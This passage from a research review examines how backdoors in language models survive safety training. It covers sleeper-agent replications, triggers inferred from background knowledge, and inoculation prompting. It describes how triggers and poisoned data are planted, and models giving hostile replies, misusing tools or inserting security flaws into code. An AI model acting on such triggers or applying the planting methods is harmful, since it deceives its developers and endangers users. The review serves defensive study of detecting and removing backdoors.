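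The researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but acknowledge that they could not test models above 4 billion parameters. They also note that many developers now train on selected high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, which might weaken or preserve a backdoor. Their backdoor always produced the same command, and they did not test commands that adapt to the state of the computer or triggers that require more than matching a string. An agent that hid a different flaw in each program it edited would need programming skill as well as a memorised link, so its success might depend on model size in ways that tests with a fixed command cannot show.

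## Whether backdoors in larger models better survive safety training

In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that backdoors can survive safety training, and do so best in the largest models. If this holds in general, tests on small models will make large ones look safer than they are. A method that removes a backdoor from a model with 7 billion parameters might leave it intact in one a hundred times larger, and a developer who had tested only the small model would not know. Bowen and colleagues accepted the claim, combined it with their own results on how fast models learn poisoned behaviour, and concluded that a backdoor may be easier to plant in a larger model and harder to detect and remove.

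Later experiments make the claim look much less general, although none of them tests it directly.

### Five Llama models and two kinds of further training

The most detailed of these is *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication. The researchers trained five versions of Meta's Llama models to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a fixed tag came before the user's prompt. Researchers often call such a model a sleeper agent. At the start, all five gave the hostile reply to 100% of tagged prompts.

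The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with further training on prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions that do not contain the tag. One of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the replies, as ordinary helpful answers in one version and in the style of a pirate in the other.

A backdoored model already answers ordinary prompts helpfully, so training it on more helpful answers may change it very little. Training it to talk like a pirate is a big change, and the researchers suspect that the pirate talk spreads to tagged prompts, where it displaces the hostile phrase.

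A backdoor counted as removed only if the model did not lose too much performance on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. Without this condition, the task would be trivial, because training that ruins a model also stops it from producing the hostile phrase.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Backdoor training (output tokens) | Ordinary helpful training | Pirate training |
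|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | No | Adam | 181 million | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | No | Adam | 37 million | Not removed | Not removed |

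(An optimiser is the algorithm that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its weights. "Distilled reasoning" means that a model wrote out its reasoning before each normal answer, and the researchers deleted the reasoning and trained on the answer alone.)

An 8-billion-parameter model was the most resistant of the five, contrary to the expected trend. Neither kind of training removed its backdoor, even when the researchers adjusted all of its weights instead of a small added set. At a still higher learning rate, pirate training reduced hostile replies to about half of tagged prompts, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

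Where pirate training succeeded, it also reduced the models' capability. In a heading, the researchers write that it removed the backdoors without a substantial loss of capability, but in the text they call the loss "fairly substantial". They expect more training to recover most of it without bringing the backdoor back. With a stricter limit on the loss, some entries in the last column might have been different.

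### Size was not the only difference

The researchers call the results in the table only weak evidence that smaller models are more resistant, and they mention that other replications with small models suggest the opposite.

Only two comparisons in the table hold both the optimiser and the use of distilled reasoning fixed. In the one with distilled reasoning and Adam, the two models also had similar amounts of backdoor training, and the smaller model was somewhat more resistant to both removal methods. But changing the optimiser had the same effect as changing the size on whether the backdoor survived ordinary helpful training. The 70-billion-parameter model trained with Adam mostly lost its backdoor, while the one trained with SOAP kept it. Leaving out distilled reasoning made the same difference. With only one model per combination, there is no way to tell how much of any difference is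 chance.

In the comparison without distilled reasoning, the smaller model was the most resistant despite having the least backdoor training, 37 million tokens against 181 million for the larger model. This makes its resistance more surprising, because the researchers found that longer backdoor training generally made the behaviour harder to remove. Relative to its size, however, the smaller model had more training, at about 4.6 tokens per thousand parameters against 2.6.

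The learning rate during removal was also higher for the 8-billion-parameter models than for the larger ones, twice as high for ordinary helpful training and more than three times as high for pirate training. In the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training removed the backdoor in under 32 steps at one learning rate but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. If only the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps mattered, three times as many would have been enough. A removal experiment at a single learning rate can therefore make a backdoor look either easy or hard to remove, and the same rate may be high for one model size and low for another.

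Distilled reasoning made backdoors more durable in the Anthropic study but less durable at both model sizes in the replication. The effect of model size might also reverse between similar experiments, which is another reason not to rely on one set of models.

### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

The replication does not refute the original claim about size, because the two studies compared sizes under different kinds of training. According to the replication, the Anthropic researchers varied model size only under reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own replies and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The Llama experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate replies that someone else has written.

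The project page *suppression hierarchy* reports tests of several methods for removing known hidden objectives from models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning suppressed the objectives by 83% on average (range 63% to 95%). Reinforcement learning on the model's own replies suppressed them by only 13% on average, but results ranged from 0% to 98% depending on the model, the objective and the random seed. With that much variation, a comparison of three or four model sizes could easily show a trend by chance.

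Reinforcement learning may be weak at removing backdoors because it can only penalise what the model writes. If the training prompts never contain the trigger, the model hardly ever produces the hostile reply, and there is almost nothing to penalise. The backdoor would then change only as a side effect of other changes, so its survival would not necessarily show that it can resist training.

Reinforcement learning does sometimes work against backdoors, however. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to comply with harmful requests when an ordinary phrase followed them. About 90 poisoned examples raised the attack success rate above 90%. Clean safety training then brought it close to zero at every size, whether by reinforcement learning or by direct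 training on pairs of better and worse replies.

This is a success for safety training without the trigger, but it is weak evidence about the effect of scale, because differences in resistance can't show if every model ends up near zero. The backdoors were also trained on only dozens of poisoned examples, whereas each of the Llama models saw at least about 50,000. The safety training consisted largely of harmful requests, so it was directly related to the planted behaviour in a way that everyday instructions are not related to a hostile phrase.

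### Backdoors that come back

A backdoor may remain in a model's weights even after the trigger stops working. Researchers call this suppression, as opposed to removal. One way to tell the two apart is to train the model further on data that contains neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. If the behaviour returns, the model must have retained it, because the new data cannot have taught it.

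Pirate training failed this test, because the hostile replies came back when *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* trained the models to talk normally again. They came back even when pirate training had adjusted all the weights and the training that undid it had adjusted only a small added set. "Removed" in the last column of the table therefore means only that the behaviour had stopped when it was measured. Such a result is useful to a developer as long as nobody trains the model further, but the developer of a commercial assistant would want to train away the pirate speech.

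Ordinary helpful training could also fail after seeming to work. In some runs, the hostile replies disappeared or became much rarer early on, then returned as the same training continued. The researchers chart eight such runs and could neither predict nor prevent the return, though it happened far less often with pirate training. Whether a researcher reports that training removed the backdoor can therefore depend on when they stop. If the low point comes at different times in small and large models, measuring all of them after the same number of steps could make resistance appear to vary with model size even if it doesn't.

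Sanderson and colleagues also describe their backdoors as deactivated rather than eliminated, but their evidence for this is weaker. Attack success was high when both the fine-tuning data and the later preference data contained poison, even in some cases where neither was enough alone. But in most of these experiments the poisoned preference data replaced the clean data, so the first backdoor never went through clean safety training. These experiments therefore do not show that a trace of the backdoor survives such training.

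One of their experiments addresses this question. They first gave the poisoned Llama model clean preference training, then a stage of reinforcement learning with poisoned data. The earlier backdoor did not return, so the clean stage seems to have done something closer to removal, at least in this model.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) looked for what remains inside a model after its behaviour has returned to normal. They trained a single model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, to misuse its tools when it encountered a trigger such as a particular language or network address. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot train against it directly, so the defender in their experiments planted a second, known backdoor and trained that one away, hoping this would also remove the unknown one.

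Planting a second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. After the model was trained to respond harmlessly to the second trigger, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs where the model learned to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 where it learned to point out the trigger and decline. In the latter runs, the model could still announce the second trigger every time while no longer acting on it, so a model can recognise a trigger without carrying out the planted action.

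Huang and colleagues also examined the predictions of the model's intermediate layers and found words related to the original trigger, even after the final output had become harmless. They interpret these words as traces of awareness of the trigger. But before decontamination, similar words had been prominent in the intermediate layers for a harmless network address too. The words may therefore appear only because the model once trained heavily on them, and they do not show that the backdoor could return.

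### Training on the trigger itself

*Sleeper Agents*, a March 2026 blog post, seems at first to support the original claim about size. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples. In 200 of these, a tag came before the prompt and the reply was a repeated hostile phrase. One pass through the data was enough for the attack to succeed at least 95% of the time. The models were tested on 100 questions, each asked with and without the tag. Half were general knowledge questions, and half contained words similar to the tag, such as "activation".

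A second round of 1,000 examples then removed the behaviour almost completely at every size, and the models answered normally at least 99% of the time. The sizes differed only in how precisely the models had learned the trigger. The smallest responded to it less often than the larger ones and had more false triggers, which mostly became rarer as size increased.

The author inferred from this, with low confidence, that models with 7 billion parameters or fewer are too simple to learn deceptive patterns, and that backdoors resist removal only in larger models.

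The inference does not follow, because the second round of training included the trigger. The author kept the tagged prompts but replaced the hostile replies with helpful ones, so the models were directly taught a new response to the tag and could learn it just as they had learned the backdoor. Even a very large model might lose its backdoor at once under this training. The author did not test one, so the experiment has no resistant model to compare with the small ones.

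Suppose the model in the German example switches to German after the word "marigold". If its developer knows the trigger, she can train the model to answer English questions containing "marigold" in English, which teaches the opposite rule. If she doesn't know the trigger and trains on English questions in general, the model already does what the examples show, so the backdoor disappears only if the training also happens to change how the model responds to "marigold". The Anthropic claim matters because a developer who faces an unknown backdoor is in this second situation.

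Results from other small models also contradict the inference. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, only slightly larger than the largest Qwen2.5 model in the test, kept its backdoor under both kinds of training. Zhang and colleagues found that models with as few as 604 million parameters still produced gibberish after clean supervised and preference training. Neither result requires the model to have any concept of deception, since a link between a string and a reply can persist just because later training has not affected it.

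### Earlier results with small models

Other small models have lost their backdoors during training that did not include the trigger. The Llama replication reports that ordinary helpful training removed the backdoors in a model by Sara Price and in models from two other sources, with minimal loss of capability. Price and colleagues published *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* in 2024. One of the models they released, described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), is a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters that repeats a hostile phrase after a fixed tag. The replication does not specify which of Price's models it used, so the trigger may have been this tag or something else.

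The replication was partly a response to several groups' failed attempts to build backdoors that survive ordinary helpful training. These groups used smaller models than Anthropic's, with around 13 billion parameters, and trained the backdoor on fewer examples. Either difference could explain why their backdoors were so easy to remove. However, the backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter Llama resisted removal, which counts against the idea that small size alone makes a backdoor easy to remove.

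Souly and colleagues also tested their stand-in for safety training on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It had almost eliminated the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, but in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples weakened the backdoor considerably without eliminating it. This difference is not evidence about size either, because the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo is unknown and the researchers planted the two backdoors at different stages of training.

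### A clean test of size

To settle the question, a researcher would start with several model sizes from one family, all with the same pretraining data and earlier post-training. Even the Llama replication does not quite meet this condition, because its larger models came from release 3.3 and its smaller ones from release 3.1.

The researcher would then have to make the backdoors equally strong before trying to remove them, and a 100% attack success rate in every model doesn't show that they are. Suppose one model gives the planted hostile reply with a probability of 99% and another with 99.99%. On 100 test prompts they would look nearly identical, but in log-odds they start at 4.6 and 9.2. If removal training lowers both by 6, they end at −1.4 and 3.2, which correspond to attack success rates of about 20% and 96%. The first backdoor seems mostly gone and the second seems to have survived,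 but only because the second started out stronger. She should therefore measure the probability of the planted reply directly and stop each model's backdoor training at the same value.

Models of different sizes may need different amounts of training to reach the same backdoor strength. Larger models, for example, may learn the backdoor from fewer examples, and the amount of backdoor training may itself affect how well the backdoor survives. One solution is to run the experiment twice, once with the same backdoor strength for every size and once with the same training examples. The removal training also needs a fixed number of examples. Because the best learning rate can differ between sizes, researchers should try several rates for each model and compare the results at the same loss of general capability.

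The removal data must leave out both "marigold" and any other planted triggers. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found in three model families that training a model to ignore one trigger can also suppress backdoors with other triggers. Teaching the model to ignore a different planted code word could therefore weaken the "marigold" backdoor, even if "marigold" never appeared in the data. For comparison, a parallel run that did include "marigold" would show how easily each model can unlearn the behaviour when the training addresses it directly.

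Finally, after the backdoor seems to be gone, she should keep training each model on harmless data to see whether the backdoor returns. She should also repeat the whole experiment with several seeds. If the original claim is right, the same removal training should lower the log-odds less in larger models than in smaller ones, and that difference should remain after the extra training.

Two experiments come fairly close to this design, but their results differ. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern with model size for most of their attacks, while in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* attack success after clean post-training rose steeply with model size. Neither team could properly compare the strength of most backdoors before post-training, because the models could not yet hold a conversation. The larger agents in the second experiment may therefore have started with stronger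 backdoors.

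## Triggers that the model must infer from background knowledge

In most backdoor experiments, someone who read all the training data could find both the trigger and the behaviour in it. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) built what they call inductive backdoors, in which neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the training data, so the model has to arrive at both by generalising. To do this it must draw on what it learned in pretraining, and small models have learned less. If any kind of backdoor appears in large models after tests on small ones have found nothing, it is likely to be this kind.

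### A film character and the year 1984

In *The Terminator*, which takes place in 1984, Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a machine programmed to kill. In the sequels he plays a similar machine programmed to protect people. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on goals that match those of the protective machine. The training data contained only benevolent goals and did not include the year 1984.

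The researchers then told the model in a prompt that the year was 1984, and it took on the killer's goals, the opposite of what it had learned in training. In a discussion of their post, the researchers write that the model "sometimes" settles on the villain, so the experiment is good evidence that such a backdoor can arise, but not that it works reliably.

To behave this way, a model has to make connections and use facts that are not in the training data. It has to connect the goals with the Terminator films, and know that the machine in the first film was a killer and that the film takes place in 1984. It also has to treat the year in the prompt as a clue to which machine it should be.

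One reader of the post pointed out that the result is easier to understand because the goals are so specific that anyone who knows the films would recognise them. The authors agreed but replied that developers generally won't know in advance what a model can extrapolate from its background knowledge.

They added that the films also support the opposite prediction. In *Terminator Genisys*, one of the sequels, the protective machine says it has guarded the heroine since 1973, and the film shows it guarding her in 1984. The training data also includes the statement about 1973, so the model could reasonably have inferred that it should protect her in 1984 too. This makes the effect of size hard to predict, even if larger models always have more knowledge. A small model might have learned nothing about the films, a larger one only about the famous first film, and a still larger one enough about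 the sequel to stay benevolent.

### Presidents missing from the training data

In the second experiment, each trigger was a string of random digits with a US president's number in a fixed position, and the behaviour was to act like that president. In 57201609, for example, the fifth and sixth digits are 16, so the model should act like Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on some of the presidents and tested it on strings for presidents they had left out.

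A model can fit the training examples by memorising which numbers go with which presidents, or by learning that the digits give a president's place in the historical order. Only the second method works for presidents missing from the training data, and it requires the model to know the order already, because no training example shows which presidents the missing numbers stand for.

With some random seeds, accuracy on the missing presidents rose rapidly from chance to perfect during the second epoch, while with others it stayed near chance. Training performance improved smoothly in both groups, so it did not indicate which runs would succeed. One would expect this if memorising and learning the rule fit the training data equally well. The researchers compare the jump to grokking, in which a model suddenly starts to generalise after it has already fitted its training data. They know of no earlier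 case in which a frontier model made such a jump when generalising from facts in its training data.

Chance on this test was 0.83, which is unusually high. (A model would score about 0.83 by always answering "no" if one answer in six were "yes", but this is only a guess at how the test works.) Accuracy A is easier to interpret on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect score:

(A − 0.83)/(1 − 0.83).

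An accuracy of 0.90 sounds impressive but comes to only 0.41 on this scale.

Because the outcome depends on the seed, a single failed run in a small model would be weak evidence that the effect is absent. If each run has a 50% chance of success, three runs will all fail 12.5% of the time. At a 20% success rate, a researcher would need 14 runs to bring the chance of missing the effect below 5%.

### What smaller models did in related experiments

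The Terminator and presidents results above come from GPT-4.1 alone, so they include no comparison across model sizes. Betley and colleagues repeated selected experiments on a range of open models to rule out that the effects were specific to GPT-4.1. This replication makes the effects more credible in general, but does not by itself show how they change with size.

Two other studies used smaller models for backdoors in which only part of the pattern was missing from the training data.

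*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) repeated another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, using Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. In the training data, the answers to questions dated 2027 were about Israel, while the answers to questions dated 2024 to 2026 were dishes from other countries. A model trained this way also favours Israel on unrelated questions dated 2027, for example by naming Mossad as the world's best intelligence agency. Mahmoud and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor, but the trigger, the year 2027, is in the training data, so the model has to infer only the wider behaviour.

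They also found that a defence against other backdoors did not work here. They had identified a few internal features shared by several conventional backdoor attacks, and suppressing these features often reduced attack success. The same features hardly responded to the Israel backdoor, and intervening on them did not reliably suppress it. Only two features controlled it consistently, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel. So a defence that works on ordinary triggers in small models may fail on inferred behaviour, even in a model of the same size.

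The other study, *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), trained models to put security flaws into code when they inferred that they were working alongside other AI agents. The researchers left five types of clue out of training, such as messages between agents in a log, and then tested the models on them. A model trained on a broad set of other clues inserted flaws in 97.6% of these tests by one measure and in 66% according to a code scanner. A model trained on a narrow set did so in 18.5% by the first measure. The broad set was also larger, so it is unclear whether its variety or its size made the difference.

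When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on the same data, it inserted flaws in 100% of tests with unseen types of clue and in none of those where it appeared to be working alone. So a model of this size can recognise a situation from types of evidence it never saw in training. But the training data included the behaviour, so the model did not have to infer it.

| Experiment | Trigger in training data? | Behaviour in training data? | Model | Result |
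|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminator | No | No | GPT-4.1 | Hostile goals in 1984, but only sometimes |
| Presidents | Only other strings of the same form | Only other presidents | GPT-4.1 | Perfect on missing presidents in some runs, near chance in others |
| Israeli dishes | Yes | Only for dishes | Qwen3, 8 billion | Favours Israel on other topics |
| Code written among agents | Only other clues to the same situation | Yes | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 100% with unseen types of clue |

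No row in the table compares models of several sizes from the same family. The two small models succeeded at tasks easier than the one in the Terminator experiment, so the table does not show that they would fail at the harder task.

### Why a model generalises beyond its data

Betley and colleagues explain this kind of generalisation with a simpler experiment that has no trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples that used 19th-century names for birds, and the model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century on other subjects. For instance, it gave the number of US states as 38.

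The training data fit a general 19th-century persona (G) and a narrow one that appears only when someone asks about birds (N). The researchers treat fine-tuning as roughly like Bayesian inference, in which the evidence updates a prior belief. For data D, this gives

log[P(G|D)/P(N|D)] = log[P(D|G)/P(D|N)] + log[P(G)/P(N)].

Both personas predict the old bird names equally well, so the first term on the right is zero and the comparison depends only on the prior. The general persona has the higher prior because the model's pretraining text contained many speakers from the 19th century, and presumably none who sounded Victorian only when discussing birds. The researchers also cite Turner and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model to give harmful advice in one narrow area takes a more complex change to its weights than making it broadly harmful.

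If this is right, different kinds of examples could help separate the two personas, but more of the same kind would not. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained the model on harmless personal details that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. The model connected them and adopted a Hitler persona. When the researchers gave these examples a distinctive format and made 97% of the data ordinary helpful answers, the persona appeared only with that format. Presumably, the ordinary answers did not fit a persona that applied everywhere, so the format best explained why the two sets of examples differed.

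This account also suggests how model size could matter. The prior comes from pretraining, so if a model learned little about the 19th century, its prior would barely favor the general persona, and the model might just learn a list of bird names. But Betley and colleagues offer the account as a speculative explanation after the fact, and do not claim that it can predict what a model will learn from a given dataset.

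Earlier research had shown that models can combine information scattered across their training data. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the information is not in the prompt. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models inferred hidden facts from many training documents. No single document was enough to identify the fact, according to a summary in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). An inductive backdoor goes further because the fine-tuning data may not contain the decisive facts at all.

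### How much a failure in a small model tells us

A model that does not know when the first Terminator film takes place cannot infer from the film that the year 1984 is the trigger for hostile goals. If the backdoor fails to appear in such a model, that result is almost no evidence about a model that does know the date. This is a stronger objection to small-model experiments than the possibility that a trend changes slope in larger models, because the small models might show no trend to extrapolate.

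Suppose a researcher thinks a large model has a 50% chance of acquiring an inductive backdoor from some dataset, and she tests a small model first. The small model lacks the relevant knowledge, so it has a 95% chance of showing no backdoor if the large model would acquire one, and a 99% chance if the large model would not. If the small model shows no backdoor, her estimate for the large model should fall only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.99), or 49%.

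If she had chosen a small model that knew the relevant facts, those chances might be 40% and 95%. A failure would then lower her estimate to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.95), or 30%. These invented numbers illustrate that the value of a failed test depends on what the small model could have done. A success is informative in either case, but the *Genisys* example is a reason not to assume that every larger model would make the same inference.

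This argument does not count against what Souly and colleagues found, because their poisoned documents taught the model everything it needed.

### A jump during training and a jump with size

The sudden improvement in the presidents experiment happened during the training of a single model, so it does not show that inductive backdoors appear without warning once models are large enough. A smaller model might make the same jump later, for example in the fifth epoch instead of the second, and a researcher who stopped after two epochs would wrongly conclude that it could not learn the rule.

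Even if every run either fails or succeeds completely, the effect of model size can be gradual. Suppose 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of runs succeed at four increasing sizes. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would have a 71% chance of seeing failures up to some size and successes at every size above it, which would look like a sharp threshold.

The effect could still rise steeply as models get larger if the behaviour takes several steps, even if the model improves gradually at each one. For example, a model that manages each of four independent steps with a probability of 50% completes all four about 6% of the time. Raising each probability to 90% brings this to 66%. Testing the steps separately in small models might therefore give a better forecast than testing only whether the whole backdoor works.

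### When small models know enough

The argument that small models lack the necessary knowledge is weaker when the facts are common. The order of the US presidents appears in many texts, and even models with a few billion parameters might know much of it. But Fouilhé and colleagues showed, using questions about capitals and book authors, that a small model can know one kind of fact and lack another. Whether a model counts as small therefore depends on which facts the backdoor requires.

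However, a model can know a fact without being able to use it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 models and Meta's original LLaMA models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then gave the models questions addressed to Pangolin, without mentioning German. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions perfectly when asked, but larger models were better at acting on them.

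The task was hard for all the models. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on 300 paraphrases of each description, which raised its score from 2% to 17%. When the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, a model had to combine facts from two documents, and the best score was 9%, from a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. The Terminator inference has at least as many steps, but it relies on facts from pretraining, which may have appeared far more often and in more varied forms than facts in a small fine-tuning set.

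The smaller models also did worse when the description was in the prompt, so part of their difficulty was with the tasks themselves. The same comparison would be useful for inductive backdoors. Before fine-tuning a small model on the benevolent goals, a researcher could ask it when the first film takes place, and then ask it to play the machine from that film. If it could do both, a failure after fine-tuning would be evidence that the model does not make the connection unprompted. Otherwise, the failure would be hard to interpret.

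The way a model stores a fact may also affect what it infers. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) studied relations between facts in small models, with up to about 7 billion parameters. Relations that a model stored in a simpler, more linear form before fine-tuning tended to generalise better afterwards, with an average correlation of about 0.87. Two models that answer the same factual questions correctly might therefore differ in what they infer from new training data. The correlation compares relations within each model, so it does not show whether larger models store facts in a more useful form.

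### Testing side effects on other models

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find ordinary-looking fine-tuning datasets that changed a model's behaviour in unrelated ways. They ran every search on Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters and found 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours, including acting as if it were the 19th century. Even a model this small can therefore generalise to a historical persona, given suitable data.

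The researchers then trained five other Qwen3 and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. The side effect appeared in all five models for 72% of the datasets, and for 85% of those with the 19th-century persona. The researchers counted an effect if it was significantly above the model's usual rate, so the same kind of behaviour appears in other models but may not be equally strong. Some datasets also failed to reproduce their effect when the researchers trained on them again, so not every failure to transfer reflects a real difference between models.

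The least predictable side effects carried over to other models less often. When three AI models read a dataset and all correctly picked its side effect from a list, the effect appeared in all five other models 84% of the time, compared with 53% when all three were wrong. This is discouraging for forecasts of inductive backdoors, because tests on small models would be most useful for effects that nobody anticipates.

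Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, also measured the strength of side effects. They fine-tuned three models towards traits such as power-seeking or claiming to be sentient and recorded how 23 other traits changed. Results from two of the models predicted those of the third better (a rank correlation of 0.71) than Claude Opus 5.5 did from a description of the experiment (about 0.35). But two of the three were versions of the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the third, with 120 billion parameters, came from a different family, so the study cannot separate the effect of size from other differences.

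Neither study used triggers. Ye and colleagues also searched with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so they could not find side effects that appear only in larger models. Those effects matter most for the argument from missing knowledge. Searching with the 14-billion-parameter model and testing the resulting datasets on the smaller ones would show how many effects are absent from the smaller models.

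## Inoculation prompts and whether the model reads the trigger's meaning

Fine-tuning often gives a model an unwanted habit along with the skill the developer wanted. Inoculation prompting is a way to keep the skill and lose the habit. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted habit, then leaves it out when people use the model. In effect, the instruction is the trigger for a deliberate backdoor. Unlike a rare string, this trigger has a meaning, so experiments with it can show whether a model responds to that meaning or only to the wording.

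### Capital letters without Spanish

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model kept both habits on unrelated questions. The researchers then trained a fresh copy with the system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) "You always speak in Spanish" on every example. Without that prompt, this copy answered in English but still often used capitals, although its training data contained no English answers. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and in ordinary letters.

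The method also worked when half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Adding the Spanish instruction only to the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

Results for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters were less consistent. After training under the Spanish instruction, it gave English answers in capitals 35% of the time with one neutral system prompt, and 75% of the time when that prompt also contained "Be concise." After training under the capitals instruction, it gave Spanish answers in ordinary letters at least 96% of the time with either prompt. So how well inoculation seems to work depends on which habit it targets and how the test prompt is worded.

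### Emergent misalignment and backdoors

A more serious side effect is emergent misalignment. Early in 2025, Betley and others found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to code.

Tan and colleagues tested inoculation on three datasets that cause broad misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and a harmless-looking set of odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training with the same system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced misaligned answers for all three. It worked in GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. The inoculated GPT-4.1 models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, even though they had lost most of the broad misalignment.

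The researchers also used inoculation against a backdoor. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 insecure programs whose requests contained a special tag and 6,000 secure ones whose requests did not, and the tag then triggered misaligned answers to general questions. When every training example carried a system prompt describing an assistant that is evil only if an unusual token appears, the tag lost most of its effect under neutral system prompts. The defender did not need to know the tag or which examples were poisoned. A prompt that mentioned only "an unusual behaviour" after an unusual token also worked, but calling the assistant evil without mentioning a token was much less effective. The description fit this trigger because the tag was an unusual token. It would fit an ordinary word like "marigold" poorly, and it would not fit a trigger that is a situation, such as the writer seeming to be a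 child.

### An explanation or a switch

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. A simplified calculation shows why this could work. Let p be the model's probability of choosing Spanish over English. The loss on a Spanish answer is −ln p, and its slope with respect to the log-odds of Spanish has size 1 − p, which measures how hard training pushes towards Spanish. If the instruction raises p from 0.001 to 0.95, the push falls from 0.999 to 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. The push towards capitals stays the same, because the instruction does not mention them.

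A rival explanation is that the instruction acts only as a trigger, and any fixed string would work as well. Every training example contains the instruction and the test prompts do not, so the model can learn to speak Spanish whenever it is present, just as it could learn to speak German after "marigold".

The two accounts make different predictions:

| Change to the experiment | If the instruction explains the habit | If it is an arbitrary switch |
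|---|---|---|
| A random string replaces the instruction in training | The unwanted habit appears without the string | The habit is suppressed without the string |
| Each training example has a different paraphrase | Suppression stays strong | Suppression weakens, because no fixed wording marks the examples |
| The developer removes the prompt and looks for the wanted skill | The skill remains | The skill weakens along with the unwanted habit |
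| A test prompt has similar wording but the opposite meaning | The habit stays off | The habit may return |

A model could also combine the two by learning a switch that responds to the meaning of a sentence. It might learn that switch sooner if the sentence already produces the habit. Evidence of a switch therefore does not show that the model ignores meaning.

### Random strings, irrelevant facts and invented people

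The control experiments by Tan and colleagues favour the first account. When GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on insecure code, a meaningless tag in the system prompt did not prevent emergent misalignment. Neither did a placebo prompt that closely resembled a working one but left out the statement that the assistant's code often contains subtle errors.

They also gave a meaningless sentence a meaning by training Qwen2.5-7B to speak German under the prompt "You are Alice" and Spanish under "You are Bob". After further training on German answers with a generic system prompt, the model also began speaking German as Bob. It kept speaking Spanish as Bob if the German answers came with "You are Alice" instead. Without the first stage of training, "You are Alice" gave no such protection.

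This is good evidence that a model's existing associations with a prompt matter, but it is not decisive. The first stage also taught the model that the name determines the language, which could make a name a more effective trigger. A useful control would be to teach the model that Alice speaks French and then train it on German answers under her name. In a similar experiment with capitals, Alice's name worked less well than a direct instruction.

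Other results from the same researchers suggest that the model does not simply understand an explanation. The prompt "You are malicious" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, while "You are evil" had much less effect. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to love owls. This training raised the share of answers naming the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. An instruction to hate owls prevented the rise, but an instruction to love birds did not. The word "owl" apparently mattered more than whether the instruction was to love or hate.

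Experiments with Qwen2.5 models in 2026 further supported the switch account. They covered seven training set-ups, most of them modelled on earlier inoculation studies. Irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus, partly suppressed the trained behaviour in five of the seven. In the insecure-code set-up, one irrelevant sentence reduced emergent misalignment while a prompt describing general misalignment did not, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-4.1. Fixed inoculation prompts usually weakened the wanted skill too. Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of paraphrases restored the skill, but in most set-ups it also restored some of the unwanted behaviour.

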